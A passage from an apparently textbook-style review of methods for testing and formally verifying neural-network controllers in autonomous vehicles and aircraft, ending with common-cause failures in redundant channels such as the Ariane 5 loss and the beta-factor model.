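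Suppose the detector's error in each image is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. One error of 0.5 m followed by four images with no error has a log probability of −½ × 5² = −12.5, leaving out a constant. Five errors of 0.1 m in the same direction have a log probability of −½ × 5 × 1² = −2.5, leaving out the same constant. If both sequences push the car out of its lane, the second is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely, so the engineers should look at it first.

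*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. It compares a tree search with a deep reinforcement learner. The learner found collisions that were more probable, and it needed fewer simulations. CRLFal, a newer tool in the ARCH competition, also learns to choose inputs step by step, but it rewards progress towards a violation and ignores likelihood. In one test, a car with an automatic transmission had to stay below a speed limit for 20 seconds. CRLFal found a violation in all ten runs, after 31 simulations on average, while random sampling never found one. The rules for the input signals differed, so the comparison is only approximate.

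The ranking of failures by likelihood depends on the disturbance model. A dirty lens might shift the detected line by 0.3 m in 20 consecutive images. This sequence has a log probability of −90 if the model treats the errors as independent, which makes it look practically impossible, but −4.5 if the model treats the shift as one event. When a search finds no likely failure, the reason may be that the disturbance model is wrong.

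### Estimating the rate of rare failures

Finding a failure does not show how often the car will fail. Importance sampling estimates the rate by running dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Let f(x) be the probability density of condition x in real use, and g(x) the density from which the engineers draw their tests. After N simulations, the estimated failure probability is

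p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if the car fails in test i and 0 otherwise. The ratio f/g gives less weight to failures in conditions that the engineers tested too often.

Suppose gust strength follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the car fails whenever a gust from the left exceeds 4. The true failure probability is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so 1,000 ordinary simulations would almost certainly show no failure. If the engineers instead draw gusts from a normal distribution with mean 4, about half the runs fail, and the weight f/g for a gust of strength x is e^(8 − 4x). After 1,000 runs, the standard error of the estimated failure probability is about 7% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 7 million runs for the same accuracy.

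Suppose the car also fails when a gust from the right exceeds 4 (x < −4). The true failure rate doubles, but the engineers' tests contain practically no such gusts. They would still report about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error near 7%, and they could not detect the mistake from their data. Including some tests from a broad distribution makes them less likely to overlook a whole group of failures, but it also makes the estimate somewhat less accurate.

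The gain on realistic systems is much smaller than in this example, because nobody knows in advance where the failures lie. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested a driving system with learned perception in simulated highway traffic. Its method adapted g during sampling and was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary sampling. Any error in f also carries over into the estimate. If real gusts above 4 are ten times as common as f implies, the failures they cause are also ten times as common as estimated.

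### Checking relations between outputs

All these searches need the car's exact offset, which a simulator provides. For single recorded images, engineers usually lack a correct steering angle to compare against. Metamorphic testing works without one by checking how the output changes when the input changes in a known way. For instance, if engineers mirror an image of a bend, the steering angle should keep its size and change direction. Suppose the network steers 3.0 degrees left on the original and 2.2 degrees right on the mirror image. The sizes differ by 0.8 degrees, so the test fails if the tolerance is 0.5 degrees. At least one of the two angles is wrong, but the test does not show which.

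DeepTest, one of the tools in Zhang and Li's review, added effects such as blur, rain and fog to road images and checked that the steering angle stayed roughly the same. Its developers reported thousands of erroneous outputs from three networks that had done well in a public self-driving challenge. That count depends partly on how much change in the angle the developers allowed, and they allowed more for networks that were less accurate on the unmodified images. The count also doesn't show how many of the errors would make a moving car leave its lane, since the network may correct its steering on later images.

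Each relation exposes only some errors. A network that always steers 2 degrees too far left passes a test that darkens the image, because both angles are wrong by the same amount. It fails the mirror test, because on a bend that needs 3 degrees left it steers 5 degrees left, and on the mirror image it steers only 1 degree right. But a network that always steers straight ahead passes both tests.

Some relations don't always hold. Thick fog should change at least a car's speed, and a mirrored road may show traffic on the wrong side. Engineers have to check such cases before they count a failed relation as a fault.

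### Comparing networks with one another

Differential testing takes the expected answer from other networks. The best-known tool is *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017). It starts with an image on which several networks agree. It then uses the networks' weights to calculate how to change the image so that one network's output moves away from the others'. It allows only certain changes, such as different lighting or a small dark rectangle, and repeats this until the networks disagree.

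The researchers tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets, one of which contained road images. They found thousands of inputs on which the networks disagreed, and finding each one took about a second on average on a laptop. Retraining the networks on these inputs raised their accuracy by up to 3%. Steering networks can disagree without either being wrong, because two different angles can both keep the car in its lane.

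Conversely, as Zhang and Li pointed out, networks can agree on a wrong answer when a sensor fault misleads them all. Let u be the right steering angle for an image, c an error that channels A and B share, and a and b their separate errors:

A's angle = u + c + a

B's angle = u + c + b

A's angle − B's angle = a − b

If two channels share an error c and have individual errors a and b, c cancels when their steering angles are compared. For example, if c is 3 degrees, a is 0.1 and b is −0.1, both channels steer about 3 degrees wrong, but their angles differ by only 0.2 degrees, so an alarm set at a 1-degree difference would not go off. Adding networks that also have error c does not help, and neither does searching longer, because the search selects images that increase the difference between a and b, regardless of the size of c.

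Sensor faults and gaps in shared training data can both cause errors like c. How much of their error separately trained networks share must be measured. If the networks never disagree in a differential test, they behave alike on the images tried, but their common answer still needs an independent check.

### Measuring what the tests have covered

Engineers also need to decide when they have tested enough. For ordinary programs, they often measure the share of code lines that the tests execute. This measure is useless for neural networks because almost any input executes every line of the network's program. DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. If 50 images together activate 900 of a network's 1,000 neurons, the coverage is 90%.

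In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) state that, under any coverage measure, two test sets with equal coverage should lead to about the same judgement of the system. There is little reason to expect neuron coverage to meet this condition, because a neuron counts as covered after one activation, whatever the other neurons do, while a steering error may depend on a rare combination of activations across many neurons.

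*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives experimental evidence against using neuron coverage to judge tests. The researchers modified existing methods for generating adversarial examples to also raise neuron coverage. The test sets with higher coverage detected fewer defects, contained images that were less natural, and biased the networks' outputs towards fewer classes. High neuron coverage is therefore poor evidence that a steering network has been tested well.

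Li and colleagues start each test from positions and speeds at which a vehicle can only just complete a manoeuvre safely, which they calculate from its braking and acceleration. A safe response always exists, so a crash is the driving system's fault. The tests revealed accidents, software failures and traffic violations in four open-source autopilots. Many occurred when a vehicle began to cross a junction after waiting.

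They also argue that a system that passes the most critical tests will also pass the less critical ones, which would greatly reduce the number of tests needed. This is reasonable for braking distances but doubtful for learned perception. A lane-keeping car that handles the sharpest bend at full speed may still fail on a gentle bend in low sun.

Mutation testing measures how well a test set detects deliberate faults. Engineers create many faulty versions of the software, called mutants, and count how many the tests expose. Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, proposes inserting the faults into messages between components, for example by deleting an obstacle from the detector's output for one second. Shin calls a mutant weakly killed if the fault changes the control commands but causes no new safety violation, and strongly killed if it causes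 one.

Suppose the engineers create 40 mutants of the lane-keeping car, some of which shift the detected line by 0.3 m for half a second. Their tests strongly kill 28 and weakly kill eight. The remaining four never change a command, so Shin would treat them as harmless and exclude them, giving a score of 28/36, or 78%. The eight weakly killed mutants show where tests are missing, for example when the line shifts midway through a sharp bend.

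The method is still a proposal without experiments. It assumes that tests which catch simple artificial faults also catch complicated real ones, and Shin notes that researchers have tested this assumption mainly on conventional software. Leaving out the four mutants is also risky, because a harder test might have changed their commands. In a flaky simulator, commands can differ between runs even without a fault, so the engineers would have to repeat the unmodified drive to learn how much variation to expect.

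### Dividing the work between simulators

A simple simulator can run many more tests than a detailed one, but it leaves out some causes of failure. Multi-fidelity testing uses both. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes a drone-testing tool that estimates flight paths about ten times faster than a detailed simulator, then reruns only the predicted violations in the detailed one. The tool won two drone-testing competitions in 2025. Entrants in the 2026 competition at ICST, a software-testing conference, again had to arrange obstacles so that a drone would crash or stray far from its path.

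In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to choose the simulator for each test. They first ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator and trained the classifier to predict whether the two would give the same verdict. During the search, a scenario goes to the simple simulator only if the classifier predicts with high confidence that the verdicts will match. They evaluated the method on two driving systems in three traffic scenarios, with six searches per method.

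In a scenario where a pedestrian crosses the road, three hours of searching found 247 failures on average. Searching only in the detailed simulator found 76, and a method that predicts test scores from earlier runs found 164. Many of the 247 failures were similar, but they covered 94% of the known groups of failures, compared with 60% for searching only in the detailed simulator.

Sorokin and colleagues' own comparison suggests that the classifier contributed less to the gains than they say. Choosing the simulator at random, with everything else the same, also worked well, and using the classifier instead revealed only 17% more failures on one driving system and 22% more on the other. If these percentages apply to the average counts, about 70% of the gain over the detailed simulator came simply from mixing the two simulators.

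The simple simulator's passes were unreliable. When the researchers reran a sample of the passing tests in the detailed simulator, 20% of the pedestrian tests failed, as did 16% of the tests for the second driving system. Engineers can use a pass in the simple simulator to decide where to search next, but they should not count it as evidence of safety.

The detailed simulator can be wrong too, so some researchers check their findings outdoors. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) used a tool called *SaFUZZ* to search for failures of a real drone system in simulation, and found several that the system's developers had missed. The researchers then checked the outcomes in field flights. These flights can confirm failures found in simulation, but they provide little evidence about failures that the simulator cannot produce.

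### Reusing old tests after retraining

Each search produces tests that engineers can rerun when they retrain the network. If running them all takes days, it helps to start with those most likely to fail. Two self-driving-car testing competitions in 2026 set the task of putting tests in this order. One attracted four tools, according to the *2026 ICST Self driving Car Testing Tool Competition Report* (2026), and the other attracted only one.

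*SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues, 2026) compared that single entrant, ITEP4SDC, with random order. The score approaches 1 when the failing tests come first and averages about 0.5 for random order. ITEP4SDC scored 0.79, and its orderings reached the first failing test after an average of 55 seconds of simulated driving, compared with 146 seconds for random order. But it ordered only 5,941 of 41,600 test collections and failed on the rest. The averages cover only the collections it ordered, so its lead may be overstated.

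## Proving properties of a learned controller

A failure may still exist when a search doesn't find one. Clavière and colleagues point out that falsification can prove a system unsafe but can't prove it safe, which takes formal verification.

### The network and the closed loop

Some proofs concern only the network. The engineers of the lane-keeping car might prove that the network steers right whenever the car is 0.5 to 1.0 m left of the centre. Others concern the closed loop, for example that the car stays within 1.0 m of the centre from every starting offset between −0.3 and 0.3 m. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) surveys methods for both.

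A proof about the network does not show that the car is safe. A network that always steers to the right when it should may steer too little to bring the car back, or so much that the car leaves the lane on the other side.

Proofs about neural networks usually state that if the input lies in one region, the output lies in another. The input region is easy to define when the input is an offset in metres. For camera images, nobody can define the region that contains all roads. Cordeiro and colleagues report that engineers usually use a small region around each recorded image instead. A proof for such a region shows that slight changes to the image barely affect the steering angle. It doesn't show that the angle was right, and it doesn't cover images outside the region.

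A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed, so they may return "unknown" for a safe controller.

### Solving for a counterexample

One way to prove a property is to search systematically for an input that breaks it and show that none exists. Take a tiny controller with two ReLU neurons:

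u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

Here x is the car's offset in metres and u is the steering command. For every x, this formula equals −x. In a much simplified model of the car, the offset after the next control step is

next x = x + 0.5u

Suppose the engineers want to prove that a car with an offset between −1 and 1 will next have an offset of at most 0.5. A constraint solver looks for an x in that range with next x > 0.5. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, giving zero. Within each combination of these states the whole calculation is linear, and linear problems are easy to solve:

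- If only ReLU(x) is active, x lies between 0 and 1, and next x = 0.5x is at most 0.5.
- If only ReLU(−x) is active, x lies between −1 and 0, and next x = 0.5x is at most 0.
- If both are active or both inactive, x can only be 0, and next x is 0.

No combination gives more than 0.5, so the property holds.

A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Its algorithm avoids most of the combinations in practice. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems, by treating the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables that may temporarily disagree. It satisfies the linear constraints first, then corrects the pairs that disagree one at a time. It tries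 the active and inactive cases separately only when the corrections don't settle a ReLU. *DeepSafe* (2017), which used the algorithm to check robustness, explains that the algorithm can often ignore many of the ReLUs. Researchers are still extending the method, for example to convolutional networks in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026).

Other solvers give each ReLU a variable that is 0 if the neuron is inactive and 1 if it is active, then pass the problem to mixed-integer optimisation software. Solving time still grows exponentially in the worst case.

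### Bounding the output

Bound propagation is faster than exact methods because it only calculates, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's output. These ranges overestimate the possible outputs, so the network is safe if every value in the final layer's range is safe.

The simplest version uses intervals. For x between −1 and 1, each of the two ReLUs outputs a value between 0 and 1. Their difference u is therefore between −1 and 1, which gives bounds of −1.5 and 1.5 for next x = x + 0.5u. The true range is −0.5 to 0.5, because next x equals 0.5x. The interval bounds are too wide because the method treats the ranges of x and u as independent, even though u depends on x. They include the case where x and u are both 1, although the controller outputs −1 when x is 1.

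Symbolic bounds keep that connection by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines in x instead of two numbers. On this range, ReLU(x) is never below x and never above (x + 1)/2. Likewise, ReLU(−x) lies between −x and (1 − x)/2. Substituting these lines gives

0.25x − 0.25 ≤ next x ≤ 0.25x + 0.25

For x between −1 and 1, the bounds are exactly −0.5 and 0.5. The bounds depend on the choice of lines. The constant 0 is also a valid lower line for both ReLUs, but it gives looser bounds of −1 and 1. A verifier can try several lines and keep the tightest bounds.

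Splitting the input range is another remedy. If the verifier treats negative and positive x separately, the active ReLU is fixed in each half, so the verifier can use the exact formula u = −x and get the true range. Splitting also helps when the verifier uses only intervals, but more slowly, as the table shows.

| Method | Calculated range of next x |
|---|---|
| Intervals on the whole range | −1.5 to 1.5 |
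| Intervals, split at 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Intervals, split into 20 equal pieces | −0.55 to 0.55 |
| Symbolic bounds, lower lines at 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Symbolic bounds, lower lines x and −x | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Split at 0, exact formula in each half | −0.5 to 0.5 |

Checking twenty pieces takes little computation for one input, but a network with five inputs would need 20⁵, or 3.2 million, boxes. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes a way to reduce this work. The verifier first runs the network on random inputs and records the range of the outputs. It then stops splitting any box whose calculated range lies within the recorded range, because a tighter bound for that box couldn't shrink the overall range.

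### Reachable sets

A verifier can prove a property of the closed loop by computing the reachable set, which contains every state the system can enter from a given set of starting states. The verifier bounds the network's commands, applies them to a model of the car and repeats the calculation from the resulting set. The proof is complete if no reachable state is unsafe.

Everett warns that overestimates compound in a loop because each command affects the next input. With plain intervals, the range in the example grows by half at every step. After ten steps the computed range includes offsets as large as 57.7 m, while the real offset has shrunk to at most 1 mm. Some earlier methods introduced a similar error by assuming that the controller might output its most extreme commands in any state.

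With tight bounds, checking a single step can prove that a car stays within a range indefinitely. A car that starts between −1 and 1 is between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step. Since the new range lies inside the old one, the car never leaves the range from −1 to 1.

A verifier must also cover the time between control steps. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of an aircraft system for checking only separate instants. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 700 and 600 feet per second close a gap of 1,300 feet every second. If a collision means coming within 500 feet, the danger zone is 1,000 feet across, and the aircraft can pass through it between two checks one second apart.

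Verifiers usually cannot compute exact reachable sets. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, no algorithm can do so in every case. Practical verifiers therefore overestimate the reachable set, so a system may be safe even if the overestimate includes an unsafe state.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety for unlimited time without following the system step by step. It is a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions:

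- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is zero, it decreases as the system moves.

To reach an unsafe state, the system would have to cross from negative to positive B, and the third condition prevents this.

Suppose the example controller acts continuously, so that dx/dt = 0.5u = −0.5x, and the car starts within 0.3 m of the centre. The function B(x) = x² − 0.81 works as a certificate. It is at most −0.72 at the start and at least 0.19 for offsets of 1.0 m or more. It is zero at x = ±0.9, where it is decreasing because its rate of change is 2x × (−0.5x) = −0.81.

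For a larger network, someone has to find B. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) found B automatically for a car that follows a straight path. Their program simulates drives from random starting points and fits a quadratic function that decreases along them. A solver then checks the function over the whole region of interest. If the solver finds a state where the function does not decrease fast enough, the program simulates a drive from that state and refits the function.

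The method proved safety for networks with 10 to 1,000 neurons. The largest took 153 seconds on average, but one with 300 neurons took 746, so size alone doesn't determine the time. The proof showed that a car starting within 1 unit of the path would stay within 5 units of it. This bound is five times the starting limit, which is loose compared with the lane-keeping requirement, where a car starting within 0.3 m may stray only a little over three times that distance.

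### ACAS Xu

The most studied learned controller is the set of 45 networks that replaces the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once per second, the system either reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each network covers one of the five possible previous advisories and one of nine ranges of time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The networks take up about 3 megabytes in total.

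Katz and colleagues used Reluplex on an early prototype whose networks have 300 ReLUs each. Earlier verifiers had managed only very small networks, for instance with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex proved several properties of the prototype networks:

- If the other aircraft is far enough away, the advisory is always "clear of conflict".
- If the other aircraft is close and on a collision course, the advisory is never "clear of conflict".
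- For certain inputs, small changes do not alter the advisory.

None of these properties requires the aircraft to avoid a collision. A network could satisfy the second by alternating each second between advising a weak left turn and a weak right turn, which would leave the aircraft close to its original course.

Clavière and colleagues therefore modelled both aircraft together with the networks. In their model, the controller first detects the other aircraft when it is 8,000 feet away. In a head-on approach at 1,300 feet per second, the controller has less than six seconds before the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other. Whether the encounter is safe depends on the whole sequence of advisories it issues in that time.

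Bak and Tran found the closed loop unsafe in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They used backward reachability, which starts from unsafe states and works out which earlier states can lead to them, and simplified the problem by rounding the states to a grid. Their finding concerns the neural compression of an early prototype, so it isn't evidence against the lookup tables or later versions. The result is compatible with everything Reluplex had proved, so an assessor who had accepted those network properties as evidence of collision avoidance would have approved an unsafe design.

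### How far the methods scale

Researchers compare verifiers in two yearly competitions. VNN-COMP, which began in 2020, tests verifiers on networks alone, and Cordeiro and colleagues list α,β-CROWN and Marabou as its best performers. ARCH-COMP, which also compares falsification tools, has a category for closed loops with neural controllers.

Verifiers can analyse much larger networks when the networks are on their own than when they are in a closed loop. Tran and Xiang report that the tool AI2 handled networks of up to 50,000 neurons, and that NNV analysed image classifiers with tens to hundreds of millions of weights. But network size means little without the size of the input set. Everett notes that bounds become looser as the set grows, so a verifier that succeeds for tiny changes to one image may fail for the full set of images a car's camera could capture in one bend.

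In closed loops, the number of quantities that describe the physical system matters as much as the number of neurons. The path-following car had only two, its distance from the path and its heading. In 2021 Everett still listed high-dimensional systems and realistic cameras among the open problems. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues also tested only systems with few dimensions in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), and they called scaling the most important remaining challenge. A closed-loop proof is therefore realistic for a lane-keeping network that receives the offset and heading as numbers. If the network receives images, engineers also need a mathematical model of how the camera turns each position into an image.

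### Repairing a controller that fails verification

When verification fails, engineers can retrain the network, but this may introduce new failures elsewhere. They can also block the command that leads directly to the unsafe state, but this is often too late. For example, a car approaching an obstacle may already be going too fast to brake in time.

Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO, a method for repairing controllers that divide the possible states into cells and give one command for each cell. It computes reachable sets forwards until it finds a possible violation, then searches for other commands that would avoid it. If none exists at that step, it goes back one step and searches for a safe sequence that is one step longer. Repairs for different violations may require different commands in the same cell, so a solver looks for a combination of commands that avoids all the violations.

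The researchers tested the method on adaptive cruise control, where a car must not hit the car ahead, which drives at constant speed. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. When the researchers specified only what counts as a collision and allowed full braking as the sole alternative, the repair took 19 seconds on average and changed about 13% of the cells. Another method alternated verification with retraining, and for this one the researchers also specified in advance which states make a collision unavoidable. It too produced controllers that were proven safe, but it changed the commands in about 97% of the cells. A third method, which retrained the networks without a verifier, produced no controller that was safe in every simulation.

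In another task, a simulated car had completed 1,000 random trials without a failure, yet the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the original controller was unsafe, since the violation may have existed only in the overestimated set.

Local repair could also preserve earlier test evidence, which retraining undermines. If a recorded drive never entered a changed cell, a deterministic controller would give the same commands on that drive after the repair. The researchers have implemented the method for networks that they train in a special form and convert exactly into logic circuits, but not yet for ordinary steering networks.

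### From the model to the running program

Most verifiers treat the neural network as a formula over real numbers. The deployed program rounds its results, and the order in which it adds numbers can change them. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the formula and the program the implementation gap.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this difference can invalidate a verifier's result. They chose images for which the verifier MIPVerify had certified that no small change could alter the label an image classifier gave. They darkened each image until the certification only just held, then searched for a small change that altered the label in the actual program. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same calculation, and found such a change in 82 of the 320 cases.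 A fast method of computing convolutions accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard deliberately worked at the edge of what the verifier would accept, so this result doesn't mean that a quarter of such proofs are wrong. CROWN, a verifier that overestimates the range of outputs, proved 29 of the 32 original images in one dataset robust but none of the darkened ones, so its overestimation prevented false proofs here. When Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves, they got CROWN to produce false proofs too.

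*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) tested verifiers on networks with hidden behaviour. These networks classify images normally in one deployment environment and wrongly in another, depending on the numerical precision or the order of additions. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly on a graphics chip when it processed ten images at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed them singly. All ten combinations of verifier and settings tested missed the behaviour triggered by precision, as well as the hardest of the three networks triggered by the order of additions. However, that network behaved normally in every environment tried.

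Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces hidden behaviour of this kind. The result matters most to a manufacturer that buys a trained network from a supplier and relies on a proof to check it.

For honestly trained controllers, feedback can make a closed-loop proof less fragile than a proof about a label. Suppose rounding changes the command u in the example by at most δ. If the car starts with x between −1 and 1, the next x is at most 0.5 + 0.5δ in size, so the car stays in that range for any δ up to 1. Rounding errors are normally far smaller, but the engineers still have to prove a value for δ, and Jia and Rinard warn against assuming that a small safety margin will cover it. If the controller has hidden behaviour like that in the 2025 experiments, δ could be as large as the steering allows.

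### Ways to close the gap

A verifier can account for rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds then contain the real output if the environment is deterministic and the verifier matches its order of operations, precision and rounding rules. The verification therefore applies to one configuration, and engineers have to repeat it if an update to the car's software changes the order of additions. When the order varies between runs, a verifier that follows only one order can miss possible outputs.

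Quantised networks, which use integers or other widely spaced values, avoid much of the problem. Jia and Rinard describe a version in which every correct result is a multiple of some fixed step. If the step is 0.01 and the implementation's error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple restores the exact result. Verifying a quantised network requires different kinds of solver. The controllers that Kresse and colleagues repaired have a similar advantage because they run as logic circuits without floating-point multiplication.

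Engineers could also verify the program that runs in the car, including its libraries. Cordeiro and colleagues report that existing software verifiers struggle with the size and complexity of neural network code. Automated testing currently finds more faults in this code than verifiers do, but it can't prove that none remain.

The verifier may itself contain errors. Jia and Rinard cite reports that Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave wrong results on large benchmarks. To guard against such errors, Marabou can produce a certificate that a separate, simpler program checks. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, while an independent one uses exact arithmetic but is slower. A valid certificate confirms the proof about the model but does not address differences between the model and the running program.

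### What a proof takes for granted

Even if a proof covers the exact program that runs, it holds only under assumptions about the physical system, the sensors and the requirement. The table lists the assumptions used in three closed-loop analyses.

| Analysis | Physical system | Sensors | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, Clavière and colleagues | Both aircraft at the same altitude and constant speed, the other flying straight | Exact positions, headings and speeds | Never within 500 feet |
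| Path-following car, Tuncali and colleagues | Constant speed on a straight path, with a simple model of turning | Exact distance and heading | Within 5 units of the path and less than about 90 degrees off course |
| Cruise control, Kresse and colleagues | Car ahead drives at constant speed | Exact gap and relative speed | Gap never below zero |

Each simplification leaves out cases that matter on the road. The cruise-control proof doesn't apply when the car ahead brakes. A gap of one centimetre at motorway speed would also satisfy its requirement. Engineers can replace a fixed value with a range, such as any braking by the car ahead up to 8 m/s², and try to prove safety for the whole range. But the reachable set then grows, and the verifier may no longer be able to rule out a collision.

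Engineers can also make mistakes when they translate a requirement into the numbers that the network receives. Suppose the car's software divides the offset by 2 before passing it to the network. A proof about network inputs between −0.3 and 0.3 then covers offsets between −0.6 and 0.6 m. If the software multiplies by 2 instead, the same proof covers only −0.15 to 0.15 m. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap and describe a language, Vehicle, in which engineers write the requirement in physical terms and a compiler translates it.

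A proof can also account for sensor error by assuming a range for it. If the camera's offset is wrong by s metres, the example controller outputs u = −(x + s), and the next x is 0.5x − 0.5s. The car then stays between −1 and 1 if the error is at most 1 m. But if a damaged camera mount shifts every measurement by 1.2 m, the car settles 1.2 m from the centre, outside its limit, even though the controller does exactly what the engineers proved. If channels A and B use the same camera and both proofs assume an error of at most 1 m, the damaged mount invalidates both proofs at once.

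## What a common-cause failure is and how to calculate its effect

If a damaged camera mount disables channels A and B together, the second channel adds no protection. Engineers need to know how often one event will disable both channels to judge how much protection the second channel adds.

### Common causes and related failures

In a common-cause failure, two or more channels or units fail because of a shared cause, such as a broken part, heat, a maintenance error or a design fault. The table compares it with three related terms.

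| Term | What happens | Example in the lane-keeping car |
|---|---|---|
| Common-cause failure | One cause directly disables both channels | Low sun hides the lane line from A and B |
| Coincident independent failures | Unrelated causes strike on the same occasion | A's chip fails on a bend where B has a loose connector |
| Cascading failure | One channel's failure makes the other fail | A short-circuits and blows the fuse that also supplies B |
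| Single point of failure | A part without a backup can stop the whole function | The only steering motor seizes |

Engineers may multiply the channels' failure probabilities to get the probability that both fail only if the failures are independent. A single point of failure can also be the source of a common-cause failure. For example, a camera that serves both channels is a single point of failure, and when it breaks, it is a common cause of failure in both. Giving each channel its own camera removes that single point of failure, but a common cause, such as mud covering both lenses, can still make both channels fail.

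Common-cause failures also happen in hardware. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. The two systems had identical hardware and software, and one ran as a standby for the other.

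The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to one software calculation, which converted a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit integer. Such an integer cannot exceed 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and on this flight it was too large. The conversion failed, and the unit running the software shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error. The standby unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.

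The calculation served no purpose at that moment. It was part of a routine that aligns the unit before launch, and engineers had kept it running after lift-off to suit the earlier Ariane 4. Horizontal velocity built up five times faster on Ariane 5. The developers had found seven variables at risk of this kind of error but protected only four, partly to limit the load on the processor. They believed the other three either could not grow too large or had a wide safety margin.

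The loss of the two units was a common-cause failure, because neither unit caused the other to stop. It was followed by a cascade, in which the active unit sent diagnostic data and the main computer treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.

If each unit failed at random on one flight in 10,000, two independent units would both fail on one flight in 100 million. That calculation doesn't apply to a software fault that both units contain. On this trajectory, both units were certain to stop, and any additional copies would have stopped too.

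The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed a culture that considered only random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit and switching to its backup makes sense when a chip breaks, but here it turned off two healthy units. The developers had also used software models instead of the real units in their closed-loop simulations. When investigators later ran the real software with the flight's trajectory, the failure recurred, so the fault was repeatable and common to the two units.

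### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model adds shared causes to the calculation for two channels. Let p be the probability that a channel fails on a demand, meaning an occasion when it has to work. Let β be the fraction of its failures that come from causes which also disable the other channel. Then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Suppose A and B each fail once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, β is zero and both fail once in a million demands. If 5% of the failures are shared, the result is

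0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

Both channels then fail on about 5.1 in 100,000 demands, roughly 50 times as often as they would if they failed independently. Shared causes account for 98% of these joint failures.

Adding a third channel hardly helps if the same causes disable it too, because all three channels would still fail together on 5.0 in 100,000 demands. With two channels, making each one ten times more reliable lowers the joint failure rate only about tenfold if β stays the same. If the channels failed independently, the rate would fall a hundredfold. Reducing β from 5% to 1% cuts the two-channel rate to 1.1 in 100,000 without making either channel more reliable.

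Annex D in Part 6 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) gives the β-factor method for hardware only. Engineers can base β for hardware on the failure records of similar equipment, but they need a separate justification to use the method for software.

If both channels run the same program, β is 1 for software faults, because an input that makes one copy fail will make the other fail too. If separate teams write the programs, β is lower, but hardware records do not give its value. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study, points out that redundant hardware benefits from parts wearing out independently. Software fails through design faults, which may or may not appear independently.

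Measuring β directly takes many tests. With the figures above, engineers would see about one joint failure in 20,000 demands and would need about 200,000 demands to observe ten. Where tests cannot settle whether failures are independent, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak to make it an axiom.

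Eckhardt and Lee (1985) raise a more basic objection in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They doubt that a single correlation factor can describe software, because the chance that versions fail together probably varies from input to input. They built their model around that variation.

### When some inputs are harder than others

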